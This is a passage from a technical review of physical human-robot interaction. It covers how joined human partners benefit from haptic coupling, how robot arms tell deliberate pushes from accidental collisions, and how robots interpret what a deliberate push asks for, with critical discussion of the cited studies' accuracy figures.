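Suppose a soft link adds 24 square centimetres of variance in the earlier example. The better partner combines variances of 4 and 36, which gives 3.6, and the worse partner combines 12 and 28, which gives 8.4. Both had 3 before. The worse partner therefore loses most of their gain while the better one is hardly affected, much as in the real pairs. The original model without σ_s² predicted the same improvement at every stiffness, and a follow-the-leader model predicted that both partners would get worse and work far too hard.

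However, a stiff band also pulls the hand towards the target harder than a soft one, so the control test measured the combined effect of how well people could feel the target and how hard the band pulled them. The same objection applies to the pairs, since a worse partner on a stiff link would improve even if they got no information from the force. The 2018 comparison didn't include the no-computation model, which would have tested this.

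The effect of stiffness also varies between experiments. In the 2014 study, people joined to a better partner gained most at 120 newtons per metre and less at 60 and 180, but only two pairs used the softest band and three used the stiffest. *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot* reports that a stiffer link reduced average error when it guided people along the target's path, but made no difference when it joined them to a human partner or to a robot that behaved like one. A stiff link to a fallible partner provides mixed guidance because it transmits the partner's mistakes as accurately as their goal.

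In *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement*, Takagi, Hirashima and colleagues (2019) joined people in groups of up to four. The more accurate members still followed the target accurately, even though each person felt only the sum of the others' forces. Takagi and colleagues explain this by extending goal estimation to a single collective target, which a person could estimate without separating the others' forces. Averaging is again an alternative explanation, since independent errors cancel better among four people than between two.

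### Does the benefit outlast the link?

Ganesh and colleagues also claimed that people who had sometimes practised with a partner tracked better alone afterwards. Takagi and colleagues found the same in 2017, with human partners and with their robot. If the claim is right, people gain something from a partner that they can keep, which would be hard to explain by a spring that steadies the hand only while it is attached.

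Beckers, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2020), in *Haptic human–human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation*, repeated the 2014 experiment with 80 people. They kept the 80-degree rotation and divided the participants into four groups of 20. One group always practised alone, one alternated between solo trials and trials with the 120-newton-per-metre band, one did the same with a stiffer, 250-newton-per-metre band, and one stayed joined through nearly all of the practice with the rotation. All four groups improved by similar amounts at solo tracking, and the groups whose learning speed Beckers and colleagues could measure also learned at similar speeds.

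Their explanation is that people adapt to a rotated cursor by noticing their errors, and a helpful partner hides those errors. They also note that Ganesh and colleagues measured each person's progress from the group's average starting error, while Beckers and colleagues used each person's own. When they applied the group average to their own data, practising alone appeared better than alternating with a partner. The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which is unrelated to touch. The replication had twice as many people in the matching groups, which is another reason to give it more weight. However, it used a smaller workspace and a slower target, and lasted only about two hours.

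The failure to learn removes the evidence that seemed hardest to explain by mechanical coupling alone, but it doesn't refute goal estimation. A person could use a partner's goal moment by moment and retain nothing, just as a driver can follow a passenger's directions without learning the route.

The trials with joined partners bear more directly on the dispute. Beckers and colleagues confirmed that people track better when joined to a partner who is better or slightly worse than they are, and that the stiffer band helps more. According to their fitted curve, being joined began to make tracking worse when the partner's error was about 30% larger than the person's own with the softer band, and 39% larger with the stiffer one. Ideal weighting of a bad partner's information would never make tracking worse, whereas averaging would. Someone who favours goal estimation can reply that a bad partner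 still pulls the person's hand around, however well the person weighs the information. That is plausible, but it means that mechanics explains part of the result.

### Forces too small to explain by independent plans

Two recent studies looked for coordination in tasks with no moving target. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) first measured how fast each person moved alone, then had ten pairs bend their wrists to reach a target at whatever speed they liked. If a fast and a slow partner each kept to their own plan, the band between them would stretch. On that assumption, the researchers predicted an average torque for the longest movement of 0.1 newton-metres with a soft band and 0.23 with a stiffer one. The measured torque was about half the prediction with the soft band and about a tenth with the stiffer one.

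So the partners were not simply carrying out independent plans. The softer band produced the larger torque, although with fixed plans it should have produced the smaller one. Verdel and colleagues think this is because partners communicate less well through a soft band and synchronize their movements less closely.

Still, both partners could see where they had to go, so they only had to coordinate their timing. Verdel and colleagues favour the explanation that each person changes their own plan because they are uncertain when the other will move. People could do this by adapting to a partner, without estimating the partner's goal from moment to moment.

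In *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement*, Liu, Leib and colleagues (2025) gave pairs a harder task, in which each person raised or lowered one end of a virtual board to roll a ball into a target area and stop it there. Force feedback did not make them faster. But in the first experiment, with five pairs, it added about five percentage points to the share of time in which both partners turned the board the same way, and it shortened the delay between one partner's move and the other's. The forces averaged only 0.33 newtons, so they probably did not push anyone's arm into place.

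That five-point gain isn't clear evidence of communication, because it was the same size when one person controlled both ends. The shorter delay is better evidence, because the reduction was significant only in pairs. In a second experiment with ten pairs, Liu and colleagues separated the forces caused by the partner's movements from those caused by the ball and board. The partner's forces accounted for most of the improvement in coordination.

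Together with the tracking experiments, these results make it likely that people use a partner's force as information, at least about timing. The evidence that they infer the partner's target is weaker, because a spring connecting two hands that both make errors produces much of the same benefit by itself.

### The robot's end of the spring

A robot could estimate a person's goal in the way the model describes, even if people don't do this themselves. *Improving Tracking through Human-Robot Sensory Augmentation* (2020) gives an algorithm for this, which requires the interaction to reveal how the person is controlling their movement. But when a person is correcting the robot, it would be a mistake to follow the model's last step and combine the two partners' estimates by weighting them. That makes sense when both partners want to reach the same target and differ only in how well they see it.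 The person who pushes the coffee mug down has a different goal from the robot's, and if the robot gave the two goals equal weight, it would lower the mug by 10 centimetres when the person wanted 20. Takagi and colleagues likewise expect that partners with conflicting aims would estimate each other's goals without blending them with their own.

The part that carries over is the effect of stiffness. Under impedance control, the arm acts as a spring between the robot's plan and the person's hand, and the person's own arm acts as a second spring behind it. The two combine as

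1/k = 1/k_robot + 1/k_person

If the robot's stiffness is 300 newtons per metre and the person's is 72, the highest that Wu and colleagues measured in the dance teacher's arms, their combined stiffness is 58. Doubling the robot's stiffness raises the total only to 64, because the person's arm is now the softer part. People also adjust the stiffness of their arms. In *Human Impedance Modulation to Improve Visuo-Haptic Perception* (2024), they relaxed their muscles when the visual information got noisier and stiffened them when the force got noisier.

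Suppose the person wants the mug five centimetres from where the robot plans to put it. If the arm's stiffness is 300 newtons per metre, the person and the robot press on each other with 2.9 newtons and the arm moves one centimetre. At 30 newtons per metre, the arm moves 3.5 centimetres but the force is only 1.1 newtons, about the size of the false reading that a Franka arm can give when nothing is touching it. A softer arm makes the disagreement harder to detect from force but easier to detect from joint positions, although a misjudged load would also move the arm further.

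Delays also do more harm when the link between partners is stiffer. In *Stability Boundaries and Motor Performance in Delayed Robot-Mediated Dyadic Interactions* (2025), delays in the force between partners made novices track worse at stiffnesses of 71 and 142 newtons per metre. With a softer link, delay did less harm, but the novices no longer benefited from working together.

The controller in *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) softens the robot arm when it detects contact and stiffens it again afterwards. While a person is pushing, it compares the direction of the estimated force with the directions of several possible targets, and updates its estimate of which one the arm should go to next. Softening the arm makes it easier to move, but the person also feels less of where the robot was heading.

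## Can a robot tell a deliberate push from an accidental bump?

A hand pushing the robot's arm down to lower the coffee mug and an elbow knocking the arm by accident both register as a change in the estimated external torque at the robot's joints. Most methods for telling these contacts apart use the way the force changes over time, on the assumption that a collision is short and sharp while a deliberate contact lasts longer and builds up more smoothly.

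Zhang, Qian and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich recorded accidental collisions and deliberate contacts on a seven-joint arm for *An Online Robot Collision Detection and Identification Scheme by Supervised Learning*. The collisions lasted less than 200 milliseconds on average, and the deliberate contacts about 400. Even when both peak at the same force, the force can rise much faster in a collision. If a hand builds up to 15 newtons over 200 milliseconds, the force rises at 75 newtons per second, compared with 750 if an elbow reaches 15 newtons in 20 milliseconds.

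A robot can measure how sharp a contact is with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. A force that rises and falls smoothly over 400 milliseconds consists almost entirely of waves below 4 hertz. A knock of the same shape that lasts 100 milliseconds contains waves up to about 15 hertz. In Zhang and colleagues' recordings, collisions were strongest between 10 and 20 hertz, and deliberate contacts were strongest below 10 hertz.

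Kouris, Dimeas and Aspragathos (2018), in *A Frequency Domain Approach for Contact Type Distinction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used this difference to sort contacts without any training data. Salt Ducaju, Olofsson and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Contact Detection and Classification for Kinesthetic Teaching in Robots*, describe how the method works. The robot takes the most recent stretch of the force signal, applies the Fourier transform, and measures how strong the waves are within a chosen band of frequencies. It treats the contact as accidental if

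‖F(ω)‖ > F_th, for ω between ω_min and ω_max

and as deliberate otherwise. Here F(ω) is the strength of the force signal at frequency ω, and F_th is the threshold. The method took less than 10 milliseconds to label a contact, but it handled force in only one direction, which it measured with a sensor between the arm and a handle.

Franzel, Eiband and Lee object in *Detection of Collaboration and Collision Events during Contact Task Execution* that the threshold has to be set by hand and might not suit other situations. Fisher's University of Waterloo thesis, *Intent Classification during Human-Robot Contact* (2020), points out a related problem with methods that filter for fast forces, which is that many manufacturing jobs produce such forces even when nobody is touching the robot.

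Salt Ducaju and colleagues at Lund University found a more basic problem with the frequency method. They used the torque sensors built into a Franka arm and impedance control with a stiffness of 150 newtons per metre, so the arm gave way easily. The arm's task was to lower a peg into a hole in a box. The signal between 10 and 100 hertz jumped when the peg hit the box, as expected, but it also jumped when a person took hold of the arm. They concluded that they could still use frequency to detect contact, but not to reliably identify the kind of contact.

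### From a window of torque to a label

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that combines many measurements instead of relying on one threshold. Seven people supplied the examples by touching a plastic ball on the end of the moving arm. They hit the ball hard and fast with a soft hammer to make a collision, and pressed it with a gloved hand to make a deliberate contact. While one person did this, another noted the time and type of each contact.

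The classifier works on a window of 300 milliseconds. Each of seven joints provides one reading per millisecond, so a window holds 2,100 numbers. The method summarises them as features, such as the average torque, the strongest frequency, and the ratio of energy above 10 hertz to energy below it. Zhang and colleagues began with 18 features per joint and kept 12 from each of the three most informative joints. A small neural network uses these 36 features to label the window as collision, contact, or free (nothing is touching the arm).

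When the window covered the first 300 milliseconds of a touch, the network correctly labelled 95.6% of collisions and 93.7% of contacts. It confused the two less than 1% of the time. Most of its errors were touches it labelled as free.

But a collision is usually over within 200 milliseconds, so a robot that waits 300 milliseconds reacts too late to soften the blow. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested windows that ended 50 milliseconds after the touch began, which contained mostly undisturbed motion. With these windows, the network correctly labelled only 72.5% of collisions and 31.9% of contacts.

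Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that the network labelled 68% of the deliberate contacts as free, presumably because a gentle push has barely begun after 50 milliseconds. It also labelled 24% of the hammer blows as deliberate contacts. As a result, about 40% of the touches it labelled deliberate at this stage were hammer blows. Its collision labels were far more reliable. Of the more than 1,200 touches it labelled as collisions, only 10 were deliberate. Zhang and colleagues report that a single window gives an accurate answer only after about 200 milliseconds.

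To decide earlier, they combined five successive results. If at least four are "collision", the robot reports a collision. If not, it reports a contact when at least two are "contact", and otherwise nothing. They tested this rule on recordings not used in development, and it identified 240 of 242 collisions and all 225 contacts. It labelled one of the remaining collisions as a contact and missed the other.

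This 99.6% accuracy comes from a lenient scoring rule. A touch counted as correctly identified if the right label appeared at any time before the touch ended, even if a wrong label came first. This gave the robot about 400 milliseconds to identify a typical deliberate contact. According to the paper's abstract, the method classifies collisions within 20 milliseconds, but the results show this speed for only one collision and one contact.

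### New people

Zhang and colleagues left the effect of differences between people to future work. Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) tested it in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*. They used two neural networks that keep a memory of earlier readings. The first detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the second classifies the contact as deliberate or accidental. They trained both on one person's contacts, then tested them on that person and four others.

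For the person who had supplied the training data, the second network correctly labelled 96.7% of deliberate samples and 76.7% of accidental ones. For the four new people, the figures fell to 88.8% and 65.7%. The results table has no axis labels, and these figures assume that its rows give the true type of contact. If its columns do, the figures for the new people are 85% and 73%.

Each sample covers 20 milliseconds, so a long contact counts many times. The samples also include the first moments of each contact, when any method has little data to use. Lippi and colleagues give the resulting delay as a reason for the errors, and in a demonstration the robot took up to a second to recognise a deliberate contact. The network might therefore do better over a whole contact than the rates suggest, but the researchers don't report a figure for that.

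Other methods also do worse with unfamiliar people. Franzel and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 92.5% of contacts from a person who had helped to train it and 84.4% of contacts from four people who had not. Salt Ducaju and colleagues cite an earlier neural network that scored 86.4% with trained operators and 71.9% with untrained ones. The people who touch a home robot would mostly be untrained.

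### Comparing the force with the robot's motion

Lippi and colleagues' networks take as input only the size of the force or torque, not its direction. Salt Ducaju and colleagues tried using frequency, and when that did not work, they turned to direction instead. Their method uses two rules to compare the direction of the force with the direction in which the arm is moving.

The first rule relies on the fact that a fixed obstacle can only push back against a moving arm. If the force acts in the same direction as the motion, it must come from a person. If it acts against the motion, the second rule checks how closely the two directions line up. The robot reports a collision if

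‖u_F ⊘ u_v‖ < γ

where u_v is the direction of the arm's motion and u_F is the direction in which the force is growing, both written as vectors of length one. The symbol ⊘ means dividing each component of u_F by the matching component of u_v, and the bars give the length of the result. Salt Ducaju and colleagues set γ to 6.2.

Suppose the arm is moving almost straight down, along (0.1, 0.1, −0.99). A box underneath pushes straight back along (−0.1, −0.1, 0.99). Each ratio is −1, and the length is 1.7, so the robot reports a collision. A hand that pushes mostly sideways, along (−0.99, −0.1, 0.1), gives ratios of −9.9, −1 and −0.1. The length is about 10, so the robot reports a person.

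With four operators, the method correctly labelled 112 of 120 collisions (93.3%) and 80 of 90 human contacts (88.9%). It took an average of 71 milliseconds to detect a collision and 133 to detect a person. Salt Ducaju and colleagues set γ high because they would rather mistake a person for a collision than the reverse. The robot was meant to revise its path after a human contact, and they did not want a collision with the box to trigger a revision.

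The rules can misclassify physical corrections. Someone who wants the arm to stop may put a hand in front of it and push straight back, which the robot can't distinguish from contact with a box. If someone accidentally knocks the arm from the side with an elbow, the force runs across the arm's motion, and the robot treats it as cooperation. The rules worked in the experiment because the only accidents were between the peg and the box, so the robot could get the right answer by working out whether a person was touching it.

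### How researchers make an accident

Researchers can't easily ask participants for accidental contact, because someone who agrees to bump into a robot isn't doing it by accident. The studies dealt with this problem in various ways.

| Study | What counted as an accident | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | People hit the arm with a soft hammer | 240 of 242 collisions, 225 of 225 deliberate contacts |
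| Lippi and colleagues | People touched the arm "accidentally", with no further description | New people: 65.7% of accidental samples, 88.8% of deliberate ones |
| Fisher | The author bumped the arm lightly | 84% to 93% over four classes, depending on the classifier |
| Salt Ducaju and colleagues | The arm drove a peg into a fixed box | 93.3% of collisions, 88.9% of human contacts |
| Franzel and colleagues | In training, the arm hit a dummy; in the user test, people started the collisions on purpose | 92.5% for the trained user, 84.4% for new ones |

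In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the person swinging the hammer meant to hit the arm, and the dataset contains no unintended touches. The classifier's near-perfect score therefore shows how well it separates hard, brief forces from gentle, longer ones, but not how well it would recognize an accidental bump from someone reaching for something else.

Lippi and colleagues don't say how they produced their accidental contacts, but the amount of data makes real accidents implausible. One person supplied 313 seconds of contact for training the second network, and half of it was accidental. If each accident lasted 200 milliseconds, that person would have had nearly 800 accidents.

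Fisher used a Franka arm that was either still or moving between set positions. He divided the interactions into four classes: no contact, a light accidental bump, a gentle adjustment, and a vigorous shove to prevent damage or injury. The best simple classifier reached about 87%, a neural network that also trained on simulated contacts reached up to 93%, and a second network reached up to 84%. Fisher performed every contact himself, and he warns that his own idea of each type may have made them easier to separate.

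Fisher's accidents were also very different from Zhang and colleagues'. His accident was a light touch and his sharpest contact was a deliberate shove, while their accident was a hammer blow and their gentlest contact was deliberate. A classifier trained on Zhang and colleagues' data would probably label Fisher's shove as a collision, and one trained on Fisher's data might label a hammer blow as a shove. Each could still score well on data from its own laboratory, because it would have learned that laboratory's definition of an accident.

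A classifier may even have learned to recognise the object that touched the arm. Zhang and colleagues always used a hammer for collisions and a gloved hand for contacts, so a classifier could separate the two by identifying the hammer. In *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025) show that this kind of signal can distinguish objects. They had a Franka arm run into a dummy arm, a PVC tube and an aluminium profile. From joint torques and errors in joint position and speed, their classifier identified the object correctly 91.11% of the time in live tests. The tests reused the training motions, so accuracy may be lower for new ones. Even correctly identifying a person's arm doesn't establish whether the person intended the contact.

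People may also hold back when they stage accidents with their own bodies. In Franzel and colleagues' user test, the robot moved a paint roller over a table while people ran into it with a hand, arm or elbow, or let it trap their hand. The classifier was less accurate for new users, mostly because it failed to recognise some of their collisions. Franzel and colleagues suggest that these users made contact more cautiously because people avoid hurting themselves. If so, the staged collisions were softer than real ones and looked more like deliberate contacts.

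Staged data is a reasonable basis for detecting hard impacts. When a moving arm strikes someone's forearm, the first few milliseconds of contact depend on speed, mass and stiffness, not on what anyone intended, so a dummy can stand in well for a person who never saw the arm coming. A classifier that recognises hard impacts quickly can help protect people even if its label is strictly wrong. But it becomes a problem when the robot treats "not a hard impact" as evidence that the person meant to correct it.

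Two other projects don't solve this problem. Human Robot Collaboration Lab's *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts Using Joint Torque Patterns* describes a classifier that uses windows of about 200 milliseconds and combines many decision trees. To keep the label from flickering during a borderline contact, it waits for a second of inactivity before switching to no contact or to deliberate contact. In its summary, the lab reports high reliability but doesn't give an accuracy figure or explain how it produced the collisions. DLR's *Toward Context-Aware Contact Classification Using Physics-Based Semantic Knowledge* takes its training labels from physics simulations and tests the result on a humanoid robot. A simulation can predict which contacts a task should produce, such as a hand meeting a table, but it can't establish what a person intended when they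 touched the robot.

A better test would have people work near the arm while concentrating on something else, then ask them after each contact whether they had meant to touch it. None of these studies did this, and it would be slow. If a person touched the arm by accident twice a day, it would take 121 days to collect as many accidents as Zhang and colleagues had collisions in their final test. People might also misremember, or be embarrassed to admit that they had bumped into a robot.

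### A panicked shove and a slow lean

A deliberate push can produce a force much like that of an accidental collision. Suppose the robot is about to swing the hot mug over a child's hand, and a parent shoves the arm away. The shove is an important correction, but it is also fast, hard and over in a fraction of a second. A frequency rule would class it as a collision, and a classifier trained on hammer blows probably would too.

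Including shoves in the training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Fisher's robot arm was still, his main classifier had more trouble with shoves than with other types of contact. In general, it tended to mistake a contact for a less vigorous one, which suggests it was partly sorting contacts by strength. But strength varies from person to person, so a weak person's panicked shove may be no stronger than a strong person's gentle adjustment. In the stepping experiments, expert dancers used several times more force than novices to lead the same steps.

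The opposite case is someone who rests a forearm on the robot while reaching across the table. The force builds to 15 newtons over half a second, stays there for a second, and fades as the person straightens up. The person may not realise they are touching the arm. Nearly all the signal lies below 1 hertz, so the frequency rule classes the lean as deliberate. Lippi and colleagues' robot responds to deliberate contact at its hand with admittance control, using the same mass and damping as the earlier coffee example. If someone leaned on its hand with a steady 15 newtons for two seconds, the hand would move nearly 30 centimetres.

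A slow accident is more serious when the arm traps someone. Franzel and colleagues saw something similar when their robot hit the dummy and kept pushing. The classifier usually recognised the initial impact but mislabelled much of what followed. This hardly affected their main accuracy figure, because they scored each contact by its first labels, which would trigger the robot's reaction. That makes sense if the robot reacts at once, but if it misses the impact, it may mistake the steady pressure that follows for someone guiding the arm.

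More training data can't fully solve these cases. If a lean and a push produce the same torques, a classifier that uses only torque must give them the same label. The robot needs other information to tell them apart. Fisher describes a method by De Luca and Flacco that uses a camera to locate the contact and checks whether people are expected to touch the robot there. A camera could show that a person is resting a forearm on the middle of the robot's arm while looking elsewhere. But it would help less if the person steadied themselves with a hand on the gripper, because they would also hold the gripper to move the mug.

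### How often accidents happen

How far a robot should trust a label also depends on how common accidents are. Lippi and colleagues' rates for new people can illustrate this. They are rates per sample, but the example treats each sample as a separate contact. If a is the share of contacts that are accidental, then the share of accidents among the contacts labelled deliberate is

0.343a / (0.343a + 0.888(1 − a))

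where 0.343 is the chance that an accidental contact gets the wrong label, and 0.888 is the chance that a deliberate one gets the right label.

If 100 of 1,000 contacts are accidental, the classifier labels about 799 of the 900 deliberate contacts and about 34 of the accidents as deliberate, so about 4% of its "deliberate" labels are wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 are accidental, the same classifier labels about 89 deliberate contacts and 309 accidents as deliberate, so about 78% of those labels are wrong.

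| Share of contacts that are accidental | Accidents among contacts labelled deliberate | Deliberate contacts among those labelled accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 61% |
| 50% | 28% | 15% |
| 90% | 78% | 2% |

Reading Lippi and colleagues' table the other way changes this only slightly. Accidents then make up about 3% of the contacts labelled deliberate in the first case and 74% in the last.

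The last column matters for a robot that is supposed to accept correction, because when accidents are rare, most of the contacts it labels accidental are deliberate. A person teaching an arm by hand might touch it on purpose dozens of times and bump it once or twice. If the robot ignored every contact it labeled accidental, it would mostly be ignoring deliberate corrections. In a narrow kitchen where people keep brushing past the arm, it would instead often follow unintended pushes.

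Zhang and colleagues' confidence figures depend on a similar assumption. They estimate that a collision label based on five early windows is right 99% of the time and a contact label 72%. They assume that a quarter of windows contain a collision, a quarter contain a contact and half contain neither. Those were roughly the proportions in their dataset, but a robot arm in real use is untouched most of the time. They also treat the five results as independent, although windows that start one millisecond apart share 299 of their 300 milliseconds.

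In principle, a robot could estimate the share of accidents from its own labels. With Lippi and colleagues' rates, it should label 65.7% of accidents and 11.2% of deliberate contacts as accidental. If it gives that label to 30% of all contacts, the true share of accidents is

a = (0.30 − 0.112) / (0.657 − 0.112)

or about 34%. A robot could keep such an estimate for each room, or for each person it works with. But the answer is only as good as the error rates, and the rate for accidents almost certainly comes from staged ones. If the classifier recognised only 40% of real accidents, the same labels would mean that about 65% of the contacts were accidental.

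## Once a touch is known to be deliberate, what is it asking for?

Suppose the robot arm carries the mug past an open laptop and the person pushes the arm sideways. The person may want the mug to take a different path this time, the arm to keep well clear of the laptop, or the arm to stop. The force could be the same in each case.

The simplest approach is to give every push one meaning. Song, Liang and Zheng (2025), in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat any contact as a request to go in the direction of the force. The robot averages the force F over a short window and shifts its path by

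Δx = α · min(‖F‖, F_max) · f

where f is the direction of the force, F_max is a cap, and α sets how far each newton moves the path. If α were one centimetre per newton, a 15-newton push would make the path bulge by 15 centimetres. A harder push also changes a longer stretch of the path. The bulge always shrinks to nothing before the end, so the arm still arrives at its original goal.

Song and colleagues demonstrated this on a Franka arm in a computer disassembly task, with an obstacle that the cameras had missed. One sideways push sent the arm around an upright computer case, and one upward push sent it over a larger case lying flat. In another run, the operator pushed early, needed two more pushes to clear the case, the last of them too hard, and then pushed down to bring the arm back sooner. The researchers had set the robot's sensitivity by hand.

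In these demonstrations, the operator always wanted what the method assumed. But the path always ends at the same goal, so no push can make this robot stop or go somewhere else.

### Five possible requests

*TATIC*, a later paper by the same researchers (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026), expands the set of possible meanings by sorting brief touches on a seven-joint arm into five requests. A neural network uses changes in the estimated force and the robot's situation over a short window to identify the request and its details, such as how far to move or how much to slow down.

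| Request | What the robot does | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Bends the path ahead, then rejoins it | 0.879 | 0.846 | 0.862 |
| Yield | Enlarges the zone the arm must avoid | 0.894 | 0.865 | 0.879 |
| Slow | Follows the same path at a lower speed | 0.931 | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| Stop | Holds its position until the person taps it repeatedly | 0.914 | 0.889 | 0.901 |
| Switch target | Takes one of two possible next targets | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.951 |

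Precision is the share of touches labelled "stop" that really were requests to stop. Recall is the share of real stop requests that got that label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that labelled every touch "stop" would have perfect recall for that request, but if a fifth of the touches were stop requests, its precision would be 0.2 and its F1 0.33. The macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five requests, was 0.904.

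The data came from 500 episodes across 100 robot movements, with contacts lasting 0.53 to 1.98 seconds. Song and colleagues kept 15% of the movements, or roughly 75 episodes, for the final test. If the five requests were equally common, only about 15 of those episodes were requests to stop, so the recall of 0.889 is a rough figure. At that recall, the robot misclassified about one stop request in nine and would have kept moving.

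The network most often confused guide with yield, because people express both with a sideways push. If the person wants the arm to keep clear of the laptop but the robot interprets the push as a guide, it makes a detour but leaves the zone around the laptop unchanged, so it may come just as close on the next trip. The robot could ask the person what they meant whenever the network's confidence was low, since that confidence differed from the actual accuracy by only about four percentage points on average.

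### What the robot has to know besides the force

Song and colleagues tested versions of the network with less information to find out what it used to interpret a touch. Each row below adds to the information in the row before it.

| Information available | F1 for the five requests | F1 for choosing between two targets |
|---|---|---|
| Planned speed, and the size and direction of the force | 0.583 | 0.524 |
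| Plus the distance from the contact to the edge of the safety zone | 0.712 | 0.557 |
| Plus how well the force lined up with the way out of the zone and with each target | 0.841 | 0.891 |
| Plus whether the next target was in doubt, and where on the arm the person pushed | 0.904 | 0.938 |

Speed and force give some information about what the person is asking for, since a score of 0.583 is far above the roughly 0.2 expected from random guessing among five equally common requests. But they give almost no information about which target the person wants, since a score of 0.524 is barely better than the 0.5 that comes from ignoring the touch. A push to the left identifies a target only if the robot knows which target is on the left. Once the network could compare the push with the directions of the two targets, the score rose to 0.891.

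The last row includes the state of the task. The robot's planner gives each possible next target a probability, π₀ and π₁, and measures its own uncertainty as

U = −(π₀ log₂ π₀ + π₁ log₂ π₁)

U is 1 when the planner rates the targets equally and about 0.47 when it favours one by 90% to 10%. When U exceeds a set threshold, the planner sends the network a signal that the next target is in doubt. A push then is presumably more likely to be about the choice of target. Song and colleagues added this signal and the touch's location at the same time, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

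Even the direction in which a person wanted to guide the arm was hard to infer from speed and force alone. The network's estimate was off by the equivalent of about 42 degrees, compared with 24 degrees when it had all its inputs. People may not push exactly in the direction they want the arm to move, and the force estimate contains errors.

These results qualify a claim that a researcher named Wang made to MIT News in March 2025. Wang called physically nudging a robot the most direct way to specify intent "without losing any of the information". Wang was comparing a nudge with tracing a path on a flat camera image, which loses the depth information that a nudge preserves. But a nudge doesn't show whether the person wants a detour or a wider safety zone.

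The meaning of a push also depends on which way the arm is moving. A push towards the window runs across the arm's motion if the arm is moving along the window, and against it if the arm is moving away. Song and colleagues therefore describe the force relative to the arm's planned direction of travel. When they used fixed room coordinates instead, the F1 score fell from 0.889 on familiar layouts to 0.614 on 250 episodes in rearranged workspaces. Adding shifted and rotated copies of the training data raised the score to 0.753, while using directions relative to the arm's travel raised it to 0.871.

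That test covers new layouts, but it may not cover new people. Song and colleagues don't say how many people pushed the arm, who they were, or who decided what each touch meant. As with Fisher's staged contacts, people who knew the categories may have made touches that were easier to sort than those of people who didn't. The researchers list the fixed set of requests and the lack of adaptation to individual users as limitations.

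### What people do without a code

*Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* gives some idea of how untrained people would touch a robot. Twelve people aged 19 to 67, recruited through fliers, interacted with a humanoid in a virtual living room. In one scene the robot was about to roll over the participant's puzzle, in another it stood in their way, and in a third it was putting balls on the wrong mat. In the other two, participants had to get its attention or thank it for a cake. They had to use touch, but could choose any kind.

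Pushes and taps each appeared in four of the five scenes, so the gesture alone would not have identified the message. The location of a touch varied with the message and helped more, but it was not decisive either, because the shoulder was the most common place to touch both when people wanted the robot's attention and when they wanted it out of their way.

The study can't show whether force would have distinguished these messages, because the virtual robot tracked only hand position. Each trial also ended after the first gesture, and in the puzzle and ball scenes the robot stopped moving at any contact, so nobody had to try again after a misunderstanding.

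### Signals agreed in advance

A robot can avoid much of this ambiguity if the person learns a code that gives each gesture a set meaning, even one it doesn't naturally have. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Tactile Gesture Recognition Based on Full-body Modular E-skin*, covered an arm with a skin of 2,112 pressure sensors. A poke pauses or resumes the robot, a double pat sends it to the next point on its route, and a grab opens or closes the gripper. The system recognised gestures with 91.1% accuracy on a test set of 95. Jiang and colleagues don't say who performed the gestures, and the arm stood still while they recorded them.

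Similar codes also work on robots without a touch-sensitive skin. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, used a Franka arm's own joint sensors to tell taps, pushes and grabs apart. One of their best networks classified 95.8% of contact correctly in an arm posture that was not in its training data. It failed on 7.8% of pushes, against 3.9% of taps and 1.1% of grabs. All the touches were on the last link or the tool, and Song, Yang and colleagues don't report how many people made them. A system like this identifies the gesture, so someone still has to decide what a push should mean. In *SixthSense* (2026), which estimates contacts on a humanoid from its joint sensors, a fixed rule makes a pull on the arm mean "stand up".

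Sinico, Boschetti and Neto (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, used a code that most people already know, the digits 0 to 9. People drew the digits with a finger on a 12-centimetre square of plexiglass fixed to the end of a seven-joint KUKA arm. The plate had no sensors, so the robot had to recognise each digit from the forces that reached its joints, typically only one or two newtons. Each drawing took about two seconds, and people had to follow a set pattern without lifting their finger.

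The researchers built two training sets of 1,500 drawings each. One person drew the whole first set, and three people drew 500 each for the second. The researchers trained a network on each set and had people draw every digit ten times, first with the arm in its usual posture and then in ten others.

| Who drew the training digits | Who tested the system | Usual posture | Other postures |
|---|---|---|---|
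| One person | The same person | 99% | 97.4% |
| One person | A new person | 46% | 45.2% |
| Three people | One of the three | 100% | 96.9% |
| Three people | A new person | 92% | 94.1% |

Both sets were the same size, so the improvement for the new person came from the variety of people. The network trained on one person scored 100% on that person's held-out drawings but lower on the new person's, so TATIC's high score on held-out touches may not carry over to strangers either. However, these results for new users seem to come from a single tester, who had to draw the digits in the prescribed way.

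With ten options and 92% accuracy, a digit conveys about 2.7 bits in two seconds, according to the formula used earlier for the 12 directions. The followers in Mojtahedi and colleagues' study needed nearly half a minute to get about as much information from a partner's arm. But a digit has no meaning of its own. In the demonstration, 1 stood for an apple, 2 for an orange and 3 for a lemon, and the robot fetched the corresponding fruit.

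The demonstration also had safeguards against misreading. If the network's confidence was low, the robot asked the person to draw the digit again. Otherwise, it said the command aloud and waited for a touch to confirm it. While the arm was moving, any touch stopped it, and a double tap restarted it. The robot never had to distinguish a stop request from other requests, so an accidental bump would stop it too.

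### Adding words to the push

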